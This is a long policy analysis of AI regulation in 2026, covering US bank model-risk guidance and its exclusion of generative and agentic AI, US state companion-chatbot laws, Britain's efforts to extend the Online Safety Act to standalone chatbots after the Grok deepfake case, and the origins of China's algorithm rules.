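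The 2021 step concerned software that helps banks comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires them to report suspicious transactions. The software flags patterns such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash transactions. Launderers change their methods, so a bank that spends months validating each adjustment may always be too late. The agencies left the 2011 text unchanged and issued a statement on how to apply it. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they clarified how to categorise these systems, when testing was duplicative and how much flexibility banks had to make rapid updates. They also asked for comments. The agencies extended the guidance carefully, adjusting the duties to suit the new use as they applied them.

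Companies also adopted the guidance without any regulator telling them to. Google's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023) used it for machine-learning models but excluded large language models and consumer lending. The Fintech Open Source Foundation's *SR 11-7* lists the 2011 guidance as a reference for the foundation's AI governance framework. Fintech firms have a commercial reason to follow the guidance, since a bank that buys a model is supposed to validate it and will ask the seller for documents. Colorado's rules for insurers, with their inventories, version numbers and monitoring, closely resemble the bank guidance, though this does not prove that the state copied it. A firm that borrows these practices usually has no examiner to read its inventory and validation reports, as a bank does.

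### Validating a credit score

Validation has three parts. A review of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, data and assumptions. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened.

All three are practical for a credit-scoring model. Suppose a bank has built one from 50,000 past loans. To judge its conceptual soundness, a validator can ask why it includes income and missed payments, and whether the loans date from an unusually prosperous period. To monitor it, the bank can compare today's applicants with those in the original data. If 20% had low scores when the bank built the model and 35% do now, the bank knows its applicants have changed before any new loan defaults. Frequent overrides by loan officers are another warning, because they suggest the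 officers do not trust the scores or have found something the model misses.

Outcomes analysis is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the model gives 2,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. The bank should expect about 80 defaults, with a standard deviation of

√(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 8.8

If borrowers default independently of one another, chance will rarely change the number of defaults by more than about 18 in either direction. If 124 borrowers default, either the model was too optimistic or the economy got worse, and the bank should recalibrate the model. Even here, the method can't test the model's predictions for rejected applicants, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid. It is also slow, since loans take months or years to go bad.

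### Validating an assistant built on someone else's model

Now suppose the bank buys access to a supplier's large language model and builds an assistant on it. The assistant answers customers' questions about their accounts. It also summarises credit applications for the bank's analysts and suggests which to review first.

Validators cannot do most of the review of conceptual soundness, because the supplier did not design the model for lending, the bank cannot inspect its training data, and there is no list of variables to question. They can still review what the bank set up, such as the instructions to the model, the documents it draws on and the actions it can take. This review is worthwhile, but it is more like reviewing office procedures than a statistical model.

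Outcomes analysis works when somebody can check the answer. If customers ask about overdraft fees, reviewers can compare the replies with the bank's list of fees. If they check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1% (3 divided by 300). In a month with 100,000 conversations, that would still allow up to about 1,000 wrong answers. For credit applications, the bank could eventually compare the assistant's suggestions with borrowers' repayments, but the supplier may have replaced the model by then. If a summary omits an applicant's second income, no later event will reveal the omission, so somebody has to read the application to find it.

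Monitoring is the part of the guidance that carries over best to a language model. The bank can put the same test questions to the assistant every week and record how often analysts correct it. But the model can answer the same question differently each time, so the bank has to ask each one several times. It should also rerun the tests whenever the supplier updates the model, though it may not know when that happens.

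Effective challenge also becomes weaker, because a validator can persuade the bank to change the assistant's instructions or stop using it, but has little influence over the supplier. The 1997 warning against using a model for purposes it wasn't developed for is even harder to follow, because general-purpose models are normally used that way. The bank would have to show that the assistant works for each task separately, including tasks that staff invent after its launch.

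### What the agencies replaced in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 1997, 2011 and 2021 documents and issued a shorter text. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | No size limit in the text | "Most relevant" above $30 billion in assets |
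| Models | Methods using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods using statistical, economic or financial theories; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are out |
| Validators' independence | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority | Depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's structure |
| Validation | Three parts, with detailed methods | The same three parts, described briefly |
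| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Banks that depart from it | No promise of leniency | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

Orrick gives the earlier size threshold as $1 billion, but Management Solutions (2026) found no threshold in the 2011 text. The figure probably comes from the FDIC's adoption of the 2011 guidance in 2017. Smaller banks may still find the new guidance relevant if they rely heavily on complex models.

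The agencies cited supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. The OCC also wanted to reduce unnecessary burdens. Its examiners, or the banks, had been treating flexible principles as fixed requirements. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that they need not validate every model each year, a clarification that *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes as the first step in a wider review. Correcting an overly rigid reading suggests that a regulator has learned from experience, but banks had also been asking for lighter supervision, and the agencies published no examination results that would distinguish between these motives.

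The agencies gave one reason for leaving generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, which was that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI takes actions, such as making payments, without a person directing each step. The agencies added that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, took the agencies to mean that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical.

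The exclusion has less legal effect than it appears to, because the guidance no longer binds anyone. Even a bank that never validates its credit scores does not risk criticism for ignoring the guidance. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model, excluded or not, breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Non-binding guidance can still matter a great deal. Banks invested heavily in complying with the 2011 text, which was also nominally guidance, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule. In April, banks mainly lost an agreed method for deciding whether a system was good enough.

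The agencies also drew the line by technology, with odd results. An assistant that only writes text probably wouldn't count as a model under the new definition anyway, since it produces no "quantitative estimates". The exclusion matters more for a language model that rates loan applicants from 1 to 10, because the guidance covers a regression model that does the same job. A bank could therefore take its credit ratings out of scope by switching to a less predictable tool. If a bank replaces a simple spreadsheet with a chatbot, neither now counts as a model under the guidance.

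Other laws limit the damage when a bank treats a tool as outside the guidance. *Bank AI Audits*, Regulatory Council's advice for internal auditors, gives the example of a supplier's assistant that helps sort credit applications. A bank might record the assistant as generative AI and therefore out of scope. But if its output influences who gets a loan, a federal regulation on equal credit opportunity still requires the bank to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons. The bank must also protect customers' data and check its supplier. The practical danger is that the model-risk team drops a tool from its list and no other department takes responsibility for it.

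### The gap and what has filled it

Many critics of the exclusion agreed that the old guidance fitted language models badly. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argued that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit but took a risk by not replacing it. Its main concern was agents that work together. Each bank model used to have an owner and a validator, but when one agent's output becomes another's input, an early mistake can spread through the whole process. The worry is fair, but even the 2026 guidance tells banks to consider how models interact, and that principle would have applied easily to agents.

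State attorneys general asked for more than guidance and wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) thought examiners could make do with the tools they had.

The OCC's April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. By early December, more than seven months after the bulletin, there was no public sign of it. In 2021 the agencies had asked for comments at the same time as they explained how the guidance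 applied to anti-money-laundering systems. This time they excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance and left the request for comments until later.

By June, without waiting for the request, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, as PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three top regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received a set of questions, document lists and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

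The biggest change came on 4 November, when the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Super intelligence (SI) is the federal government's new name for AI, introduced by a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) noted that the framework is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI", because the April guidance covers the other kinds. It has sixteen components, including permitted use, human oversight, testing, suppliers and independent challenge. The framework draws a better dividing line than the April guidance because examiners are to judge a system by the harm it could do and how much freedom it has, not by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff to draft documents.

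The framework also deals with some of the failures described above. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework, reports that some model-risk principles "may be instructive", but that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. Monitoring may look for rare, serious errors as well as average performance, which matters for the bank with 100,000 conversations a month.

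The OCC says its framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of super intelligence sets no expectations for banks, and that banks need not use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Banks will surely read it anyway, since it contains the questions their examiners may ask. The OCC issued it alone, so it does not direct examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

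### Restraint or neglect

The agencies had good reason not to apply the 2011 guidance to language models unchanged. Two of the three parts of validation work badly for an assistant built on a supplier's model, and a bank that carried them out anyway would have produced reports that didn't show whether the assistant was safe. Supervisors who had worked with the guidance since 2011 were well placed to see this. Excluding a technology from a rule that doesn't fit it is more competent than imposing duties that banks can meet only on paper.

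But the agencies never explained which parts of the guidance failed. The phrase "novel and rapidly evolving" describes the technology, and doesn't separate those parts from the ones that still work, such as an inventory, a defined purpose, regular monitoring and independent review. The OCC put much of this into its examiners' framework less than seven months later. So the agencies could probably have written a narrower exclusion in April, keeping these principles for all AI and removing only the unsuitable tests. The OCC now seems to have understood the limits of its rule but acted on them late. The case for the three agencies together is weaker, because their joint request for information has not appeared.

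In September the agencies proposed revised guidance on banks' relationships with outside companies (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment period. The new guidance could help, since much of the difficulty comes from what suppliers do not disclose.

Examination findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether examiners have become better at finding faults in these systems. Examiners may also find it harder to act on the faults they find. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported in October that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wanted regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Under those policies, an examiner could use the OCC's new questions to find a poorly controlled agent and still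 struggle to make the bank fix it.

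## Chatbot rules in American states and Britain

American bank supervisors took chatbots out of guidance that fitted them badly. By contrast, legislators in a dozen American states wrote laws for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, and many of those laws also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. British ministers are extending an act about social media and search engines to chatbots that neither carry users' posts nor search the web.

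### From companion apps to general assistants

The American laws followed a run of lawsuits. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted thirteen by early 2026 in *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Parents brought most of them on behalf of children who had harmed themselves, or tried to, after talking with chatbots. One of the best known is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, against the company behind the companion app Character.AI. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbots' human-like features foster emotional dependence and that safeguards such as age checks and parental controls are missing.

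New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both mainly required companies to disclose that the chatbot was not human and to have a basic safety procedure, such as giving a crisis hotline's number to users who expressed suicidal thoughts. Other legislatures quickly took up the idea. Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Democrats sponsored 53% of them and Republicans 46%.

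By September twelve states had companion chatbot laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Those of Hawaii, New York and California were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported that Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

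The later bills were also longer, adding limits on features that prolong use, rules on what companies may do with conversations, and restrictions on chatbots that pose as therapists. Legislators were still mostly thinking of companion apps, and a few words in a bill's definitions determined whether a general assistant had the same duties.

### One assistant, four definitions

Suppose a sixteen-year-old uses an assistant that remembers earlier conversations and that its maker sells as a general-purpose helper. Most evenings she asks it about algebra. Sometimes, after a quarrel at home, she tells it what happened, and it replies kindly.

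*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) identifies three kinds of definition for companion chatbots, based on what the system can do, how it behaves or what its maker intends. Four states chose a broader approach, described in *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The student's assistant is treated differently under each.

| Basis of definition | Where | Chatbots covered | The student's assistant |
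|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | California | Able to simulate social or relational interaction, however the company markets it | Probably covered |
| Behaviour | New York | Retains past exchanges, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters | Depends on whether it asks such questions |
| Intent | GUARD Act, a federal bill | Designed or marketed to simulate a personal or emotional relationship | Probably not covered |
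| Conversation | Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation | Covered |

California's definition would cover the assistant even if the student discussed only algebra, because the underlying language model can console her. That makes it hard for a company to escape the law by relabelling a companion as a tutor. But the definition also separates companion apps from other chatbots less and less well, since nearly any product built on a modern model can hold a sympathetic conversation.

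Exclusions are supposed to keep chatbot rules from covering other uses. California excludes customer service bots, video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, and other states exempt research or workplace tools. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that one chatbot often does several of these jobs. An airline's support bot may also answer general questions, and many bills do not say whether its main purpose determines if it is excluded.

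Under New York's law, the assistant probably meets all parts of the definition if it asks the student the next day, unprompted, whether things are better at home. It does not meet the definition if it waits for her to raise the subject. The company might also rely on the exclusion for efficiency and research tools. A company can therefore leave the law's scope by removing the unprompted question, one of the features that could make a lonely user dependent. But the student may go on confiding in the assistant, and the law would no longer require a plan for responding if she says something alarming.

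Under the federal GUARD Act, a company's duties would depend on what it designed or advertised. This test gives companies the most certainty, since they know their own plans, and limits the duties to products made for companionship. But it lets the maker of a general assistant ignore how customers use it, unless someone can show that the maker designed the assistant's warmth to build a relationship.

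The broad definition avoids most of these puzzles. Colorado's law covers the assistant because the public can use it to converse, whatever the student talks about. Tobey and colleagues also put Connecticut in this group, and note that every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots for business purposes or narrow functions.

Washington's law, HB 2225, refers to "anthropomorphic features" and to sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns in *A view from DC* that a company using a friendly chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily stray into regulated territory. That reading is plausible for a bot that greets returning customers by name and asks about their holidays, but much less so for one that only tracks parcels.

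### Duties that transfer and duties that do not

All twelve laws require that users be told they are talking to software. This is easy to do and works for any chatbot, though a student asking about algebra has little need for it. Reminders during a conversation are more intrusive. MultiState reports that Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require one every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. California's reminder must also suggest taking a break.

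These intervals suit someone who spends whole evenings with an imagined partner. A student who asks ten questions in twenty minutes would never see a reminder. A programmer who uses an assistant for one task all afternoon might see several that serve no purpose. A bill in Congress, the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act, would go further and require breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use.

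Suicide protocols transfer best to other kinds of chatbot, because they respond to what a person types, and a person in despair may type it into any chatbot. All twelve laws require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Georgia and Washington also include eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats to other people.

A general assistant does make detection harder, because so much of what people type into it is about something else. Suppose that an assistant handles a million conversations a day and that one in a thousand contains a real expression of suicidal thoughts. A detector that catches 90% of these, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, produces

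900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones

Only about one flag in twelve is right. Many of the false flags would come from crime novels, worried friends and essays on *Romeo and Juliet*. False flags do little harm if the chatbot only adds a hotline number to the end of its reply. But Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis, and a false flag that leads to escalation does more harm. Oregon tells companies to base the extra intervention on clinical best practice. Companies that make companion apps may have had reason to study this, but those that make homework tools probably have not.

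Some limits for minors cover only features that a general assistant can drop without becoming less useful to students, such as sexually explicit content and points or rewards for longer use. The same is true of Washington's rules that stop companies from having a chatbot mimic a romantic partner for minors or solicit gifts to keep the relationship going.

Emotional dependence is harder to regulate in a general assistant. It also worries Chinese regulators, who have written their own rules on human-like AI. Colorado requires "reasonable measures" to stop responses to minors that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". If the assistant tells the student that it is always there for her, that might count. It is less clear whether saying that it remembers how upset she was last week would count, and she also relies on its memory for algebra. In August 2026 Colorado's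 attorney general published draft rules listing what the office would consider, including which safeguards were available and whether the company tested, monitored and fixed its product and kept records. Tobey and colleagues expect these rules to influence other states, which have no comparable guidance. The draft rules are flexible enough to suit a general assistant, but a company could also satisfy much of them with good paperwork.

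A company has to know which users are minors to treat them differently. Most states apply the limits when a company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate ages using commercially reasonable methods. Some states apply certain restrictions to everybody, which avoids collecting evidence of age but gives adults a children's version. This affects adults only modestly on a companion app for teenagers, but more on an assistant that novelists and doctors also use.

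Connecticut's approach fits general assistants worst. Most states require reasonable measures against harmful outputs, but Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. A company might be able to rule these out for a small, scripted companion, but not for a large language model, which will produce almost any kind of conversation if a user words the request cleverly. Read strictly, the law means that the maker of the student's assistant must either exclude teenagers or risk a violation, however good its safeguards are.

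The laws place these duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users, regardless of whose model it runs on. So a small tutoring company that rents a model must run its own crisis protocol and protections for minors. It can manage hotline numbers and reminders, but emotional tone is harder because the model's developer trained that in, and the company can only adjust the model's instructions and filter its replies.

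Most of the bills gave enforcement to state attorneys general. California, Washington and Oregon also let individuals sue, and Oregon's act sets statutory damages, which a plaintiff can claim without proving a financial loss. Statutory damages drove the suits over fingerprint clocks in Illinois, where most cases concerned missing notices and consent forms. A missing AI disclosure would be just as easy to prove. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot made a teenager dependent, so private suits may again focus on disclosure, the less important duty.

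### Why general assistants are in the laws at all

Safety advocates respond to complaints about broad definitions by saying that people already use general assistants as companions. Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, agrees that people often use services like ChatGPT this way. He cites a study by the health research organisation KFF, which found that 32% of American adults turn to AI tools for health information and advice. In *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reports that two-thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

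This is a strong argument against the intent-based definition and for suicide protocols in every public chatbot. If the student breaks down one evening, she will probably turn to the chatbot she already uses for algebra, and how the company advertised it makes no difference to her. The argument is weaker for hourly reminders or a ban like Connecticut's, because even if a general assistant can cause the same harm, a duty designed for companion apps may not prevent it.

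The protocols also have a weakness unrelated to scope. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the bills of early 2026 were mostly reactive. Many would require crisis resources once a user expressed distress, but none would have required a chatbot to end a risky conversation automatically or limit session length. The lawsuits, however, concern dependence that builds up over time, before a user types the words a detector looks for.

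American courts may also narrow the laws. Companies could challenge the recurring disclosures under the First Amendment because they compel companies to speak, and could also challenge the reports some bills require about categories of what users say.

### Why the standalone Grok app fell outside British law

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, but its drafters had social media and search engines in mind. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), describes two main groups of services. User-to-user services, such as social networks, forums and dating apps, let people post content for others to see. Search services include Google and Bing. Both must protect all users from illegal content, and children from some legal but harmful content. Services that publish pornography must check users' ages.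 Ofcom enforces the Act.

Ofcom at first read the Act broadly. In an open letter in November 2024, after reports of suicides linked to chatbots, it wrote that a site where users build and share chatbots is a user-to-user service, and that anything those chatbots produce is user-generated content. This would have been conversion, the use of an old text for a new purpose. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts that the text allows it. The Act defines user-generated content as something that another user may encounter on the service, and no other user encounters a private chat with a bot.

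By December 2025 Ofcom was stressing the Act's limits. It explained in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act does not regulate a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

In January 2026 people used the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexual images of real people, including children, and share them on X. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X is clearly a user-to-user service under the Online Safety Act, which treats an AI-generated picture posted there like any other post.

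xAI also offers Grok as a separate app. There, a user asks for a picture and receives it, and the app shows it to nobody else. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. Adding web search to such an app would change little, because the Act's search duties cover only content that users encounter in or through search results. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the rule on pornography, but that rule requires only age checks. An age check would confirm that a man making a sexual deepfake of his colleague is an adult.

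Whether the Act applied therefore depended on how a picture reached someone. Two people could get the same illegal image from the same model, with only one of them using a regulated service. Ofcom found this gap through an actual case, described it precisely and left the remedy to Parliament. That is better evidence of competence than the 2024 letter, whose broad reading might well have failed in court.

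The investigation of X has been slower. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began. Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography behind X's age gates under certain conditions. X fixed this fault, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then dropped the child-protection duties from the case, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

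### The power ministers took

On 16 February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties", as DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) reported. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the government added a clause to a crime bill already before Parliament, allowing ministers to write those duties later. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April.

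The clause adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains its limits. Ministers may use it only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, the serious crimes that the Act singles out. They may impose duties that match or resemble the Act's existing duties on illegal content, and give Ofcom corresponding powers to gather information, issue codes and enforce. They may exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds. They may cover foreign services that British users can reach, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a material risk of significant harm exists.

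Within those limits, the power lets ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act as it relates to illegal AI-generated content, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but under this procedure they normally accept or reject the whole text and cannot amend it as they would a bill.

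The 2026 Act also criminalises making or supplying "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes and are also banned in the EU. Platforms must take down within 48 hours any intimate images shared without consent, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). These provisions apply to a defined product or kind of image. It is harder to set continuing duties for a general assistant that is mostly harmless.

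### The illegal-content duties, tried on a chatbot

The existing duties are designed for services where one person uploads something, a company hosts it and other people see it. A chatbot's provider doesn't host content in that sense, because its own system produces it at a user's request. The effect of this difference varies by duty.

The Act's risk assessment duty fits chatbots poorly, because it requires platforms to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread through their service. A standalone chatbot shows a picture to one person, so by that measure it poses almost no risk, however vile the picture. A chatbot provider needs to assess what the model will produce and how easily a determined user can get round its refusals. It could test this by submitting several thousand forbidden requests in different wordings and counting how many succeed. The Act also mentions risks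 from "algorithms", which might include a language model. But Rei-Anderson, who found the word 22 times in the Act without a definition, thinks it more likely refers to the systems that decide what users see. The duty would make sense for chatbots if it covered the generation of content instead of its spread, although nobody can test a general-purpose model for every use.

The duty to prevent users from encountering the most serious illegal content fits a chatbot better than it fits a social network. A social network has to catch bad posts among the millions that users upload. It can compare them with databases of known abuse images, but a newly generated picture will not be in any database. A chatbot's provider controls how the picture is generated, so it can train the model to refuse, screen the request and check the result before showing it. This advantage disappears when a developer releases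 a model publicly for download, because users can then remove the safeguards. Rei-Anderson asks how a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts model files, could assess the risks of each one.

The duty to remove illegal content hardly transfers to chatbots. Platforms must minimise the time that such content stays up and take it down quickly once they know of it. By the time a chatbot's provider learns of a deepfake, the user has seen it and probably saved it, so deleting it from the chat history protects nobody. The useful equivalent would be a duty to repair the safeguard that failed, so that the chatbot refuses the next person who makes the same request. That would be a different obligation, with a different test of compliance.

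Complaints have a similar problem. On a social network, the person in a fake image, or anyone else who sees it, can report it. In a private chat, only the user who asked for the image sees it, and that user has no reason to complain. The person shown does not know it exists. New York City's hiring law also relied on complaints from people who could not see what had happened to them, and few came in. A reporting button would still help users who get something they did not want, such as encouragement to hurt themselves, if they are in a state to use it.

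Providers must also report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and ministers may extend this duty to chatbots. To find the material, a company must have software, and sometimes staff, read conversations that people believe are private. Rei-Anderson warns that this could compromise privacy on a large scale. Companies already do some of this monitoring. OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the account of a person who later carried out a school shooting in Canada, and the company suspended the account without telling the police. Canada's AI minister then summoned the company to explain. Regulations would have to settle both what a provider must look for and what it must report.

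Deciding whether content is illegal may be the most awkward problem. A sexual image of a child is illegal whoever made it, but other offences depend on intent. Encouraging suicide, for example, is a crime in England only if the person intends to encourage it. For material from an automated tool, the Online Safety Act considers the intentions of whoever may be assumed to control the tool. With a general assistant, that would be a company with no such intention. According to *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the company has no duty to act on material that doesn't meet the definition of illegal content.

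This may explain why lawyers and ministers describe the same danger differently. The government lists content that encourages suicide among the illegal material its plan would tackle. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives encouragement to self-harm or suicide as an example of content that is dangerous but legal, and so outside the new power. Both could be right, depending on whose intention counts. Unless the regulations change the intention test for chatbots, the duties might not cover exchanges like those that led American parents to sue.

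The last duty concerns crimes that people commit with the service's help. A platform must manage the risk that fraudsters use it to find victims. A fraudster may use a general assistant to write a polite email in a bank's name, and the email may not be illegal until someone sends it. The assistant's provider can watch for patterns, such as one account asking for hundreds of such emails, but it often cannot tell a fraudster from a bank employee or a trainer preparing a security exercise.

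### The lawyers' criticism and the government's case

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, thought that ministers could not simply add chatbots to the Online Safety Act, because its rules were designed for social media and search. Chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would make an already complex law more complex. Fava would prefer a law that sets objectives and lets companies decide how to meet them. That would suit chatbots, because the right safeguards change with every model, but Ofcom would find it harder to prove that a company had failed to meet the objectives.

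Rei-Anderson thinks "loophole" understates the gap, because the whole Act is about limiting the spread of content. He hopes ministers will not rush to extend duties that do not fit, and points out that other laws already apply. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened its own investigation of X and xAI in February, covering whether they had processed people's data lawfully and built in safeguards against manipulated images. Data protection law works well for deepfakes, which use a real person's photo, but offers much less when a chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide.

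The government largely accepted the point about fit, telling Parliament in a memorandum that chatbots work differently from search engines and social media and need more tailored duties. It said this was why it was taking a power to set the duties later instead of writing them into the bill, as evidence about which measures work was not yet available and waiting for another suitable bill would take too long. It also argued that the power was predictable, because any new duties would have to match or resemble existing ones.

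Those two arguments conflict. The more closely the new duties resemble the old ones, the more predictable they are, but the worse some of them will fit. A duty to repair a failed safeguard is arguably similar to a duty to remove a post, but a company facing a fine would surely dispute that.

The government's best argument for extending the Act is consistency. Under the present rules, two chatbots can present the same danger while only one has duties, because it searches the web or lets users share their chats. A company can even leave the Act's scope by removing a feature that has nothing to do with the harm. Extending the Act ends this inconsistency, even if the extension has other faults.

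### What had followed by December 2026

No new duties had taken effect by early December. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives a closing date of 26 January 2027, with regulations to go before Parliament later that year. Ministers were asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap, and proposed a new category of AI services supervised by Ofcom, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026).

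A separate category is a sensible answer to the lawyers, because ministers could write duties for systems that generate content without treating them as social networks. But the category may be large. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, and The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds code generators and mentions targeted exemptions. An agent could send the fraudulent emails as well as write them, so the duty about facilitating crime would matter more for agents than the duties about content. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, providers would have to assess how likely their systems are to generate illegal material and reduce that likelihood, and Ofcom could fine those that did not up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is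 greater.

The consultation does not settle how to regulate conversations that are legal but harm children, which is where the American laws started. Ministers have a different power for those, under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, to restrict children's access to particular services or features, for example with age limits, curfews or limits on screen time. The News International reports that restrictions on sexual conversations with minors and compulsory breaks for under-18s are on the way. The student with the algebra homework would then have British protections much like the American ones, but they would come from a law about who may use a service and for how long. The law about content would still cover only crimes.

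## China's sequence of rules from recommendation algorithms to chatbots

British ministers want a new legal category for chatbots to avoid treating them as social networks. Chinese regulators have created several such categories since the end of 2021, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, labels on AI-made content and chatbots that imitate people. The older rules stay in force beneath the newer ones, so this is layering on a large scale, whereas the EU wrote a single statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator originally set up to control online content, has led the work.

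### From news feeds to face swaps

The first rule grew out of a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Toutiao's software picked stories to match each reader's interests, and in December 2016 ByteDance's founder told a magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief. Before this kind of software, the Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how the party's main newspaper attacked the founder's claim and how, in April 2018, the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

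The rule on recommendation algorithms covered much more than news by the time it appeared. In 2020 a magazine exposé described how two food-delivery companies' algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights. The public outcry led the CAC to add protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The competition regulator co-signed the final text, which added a ban on using algorithms to compete unfairly. Users gained the right to turn off recommendations and to get an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests.

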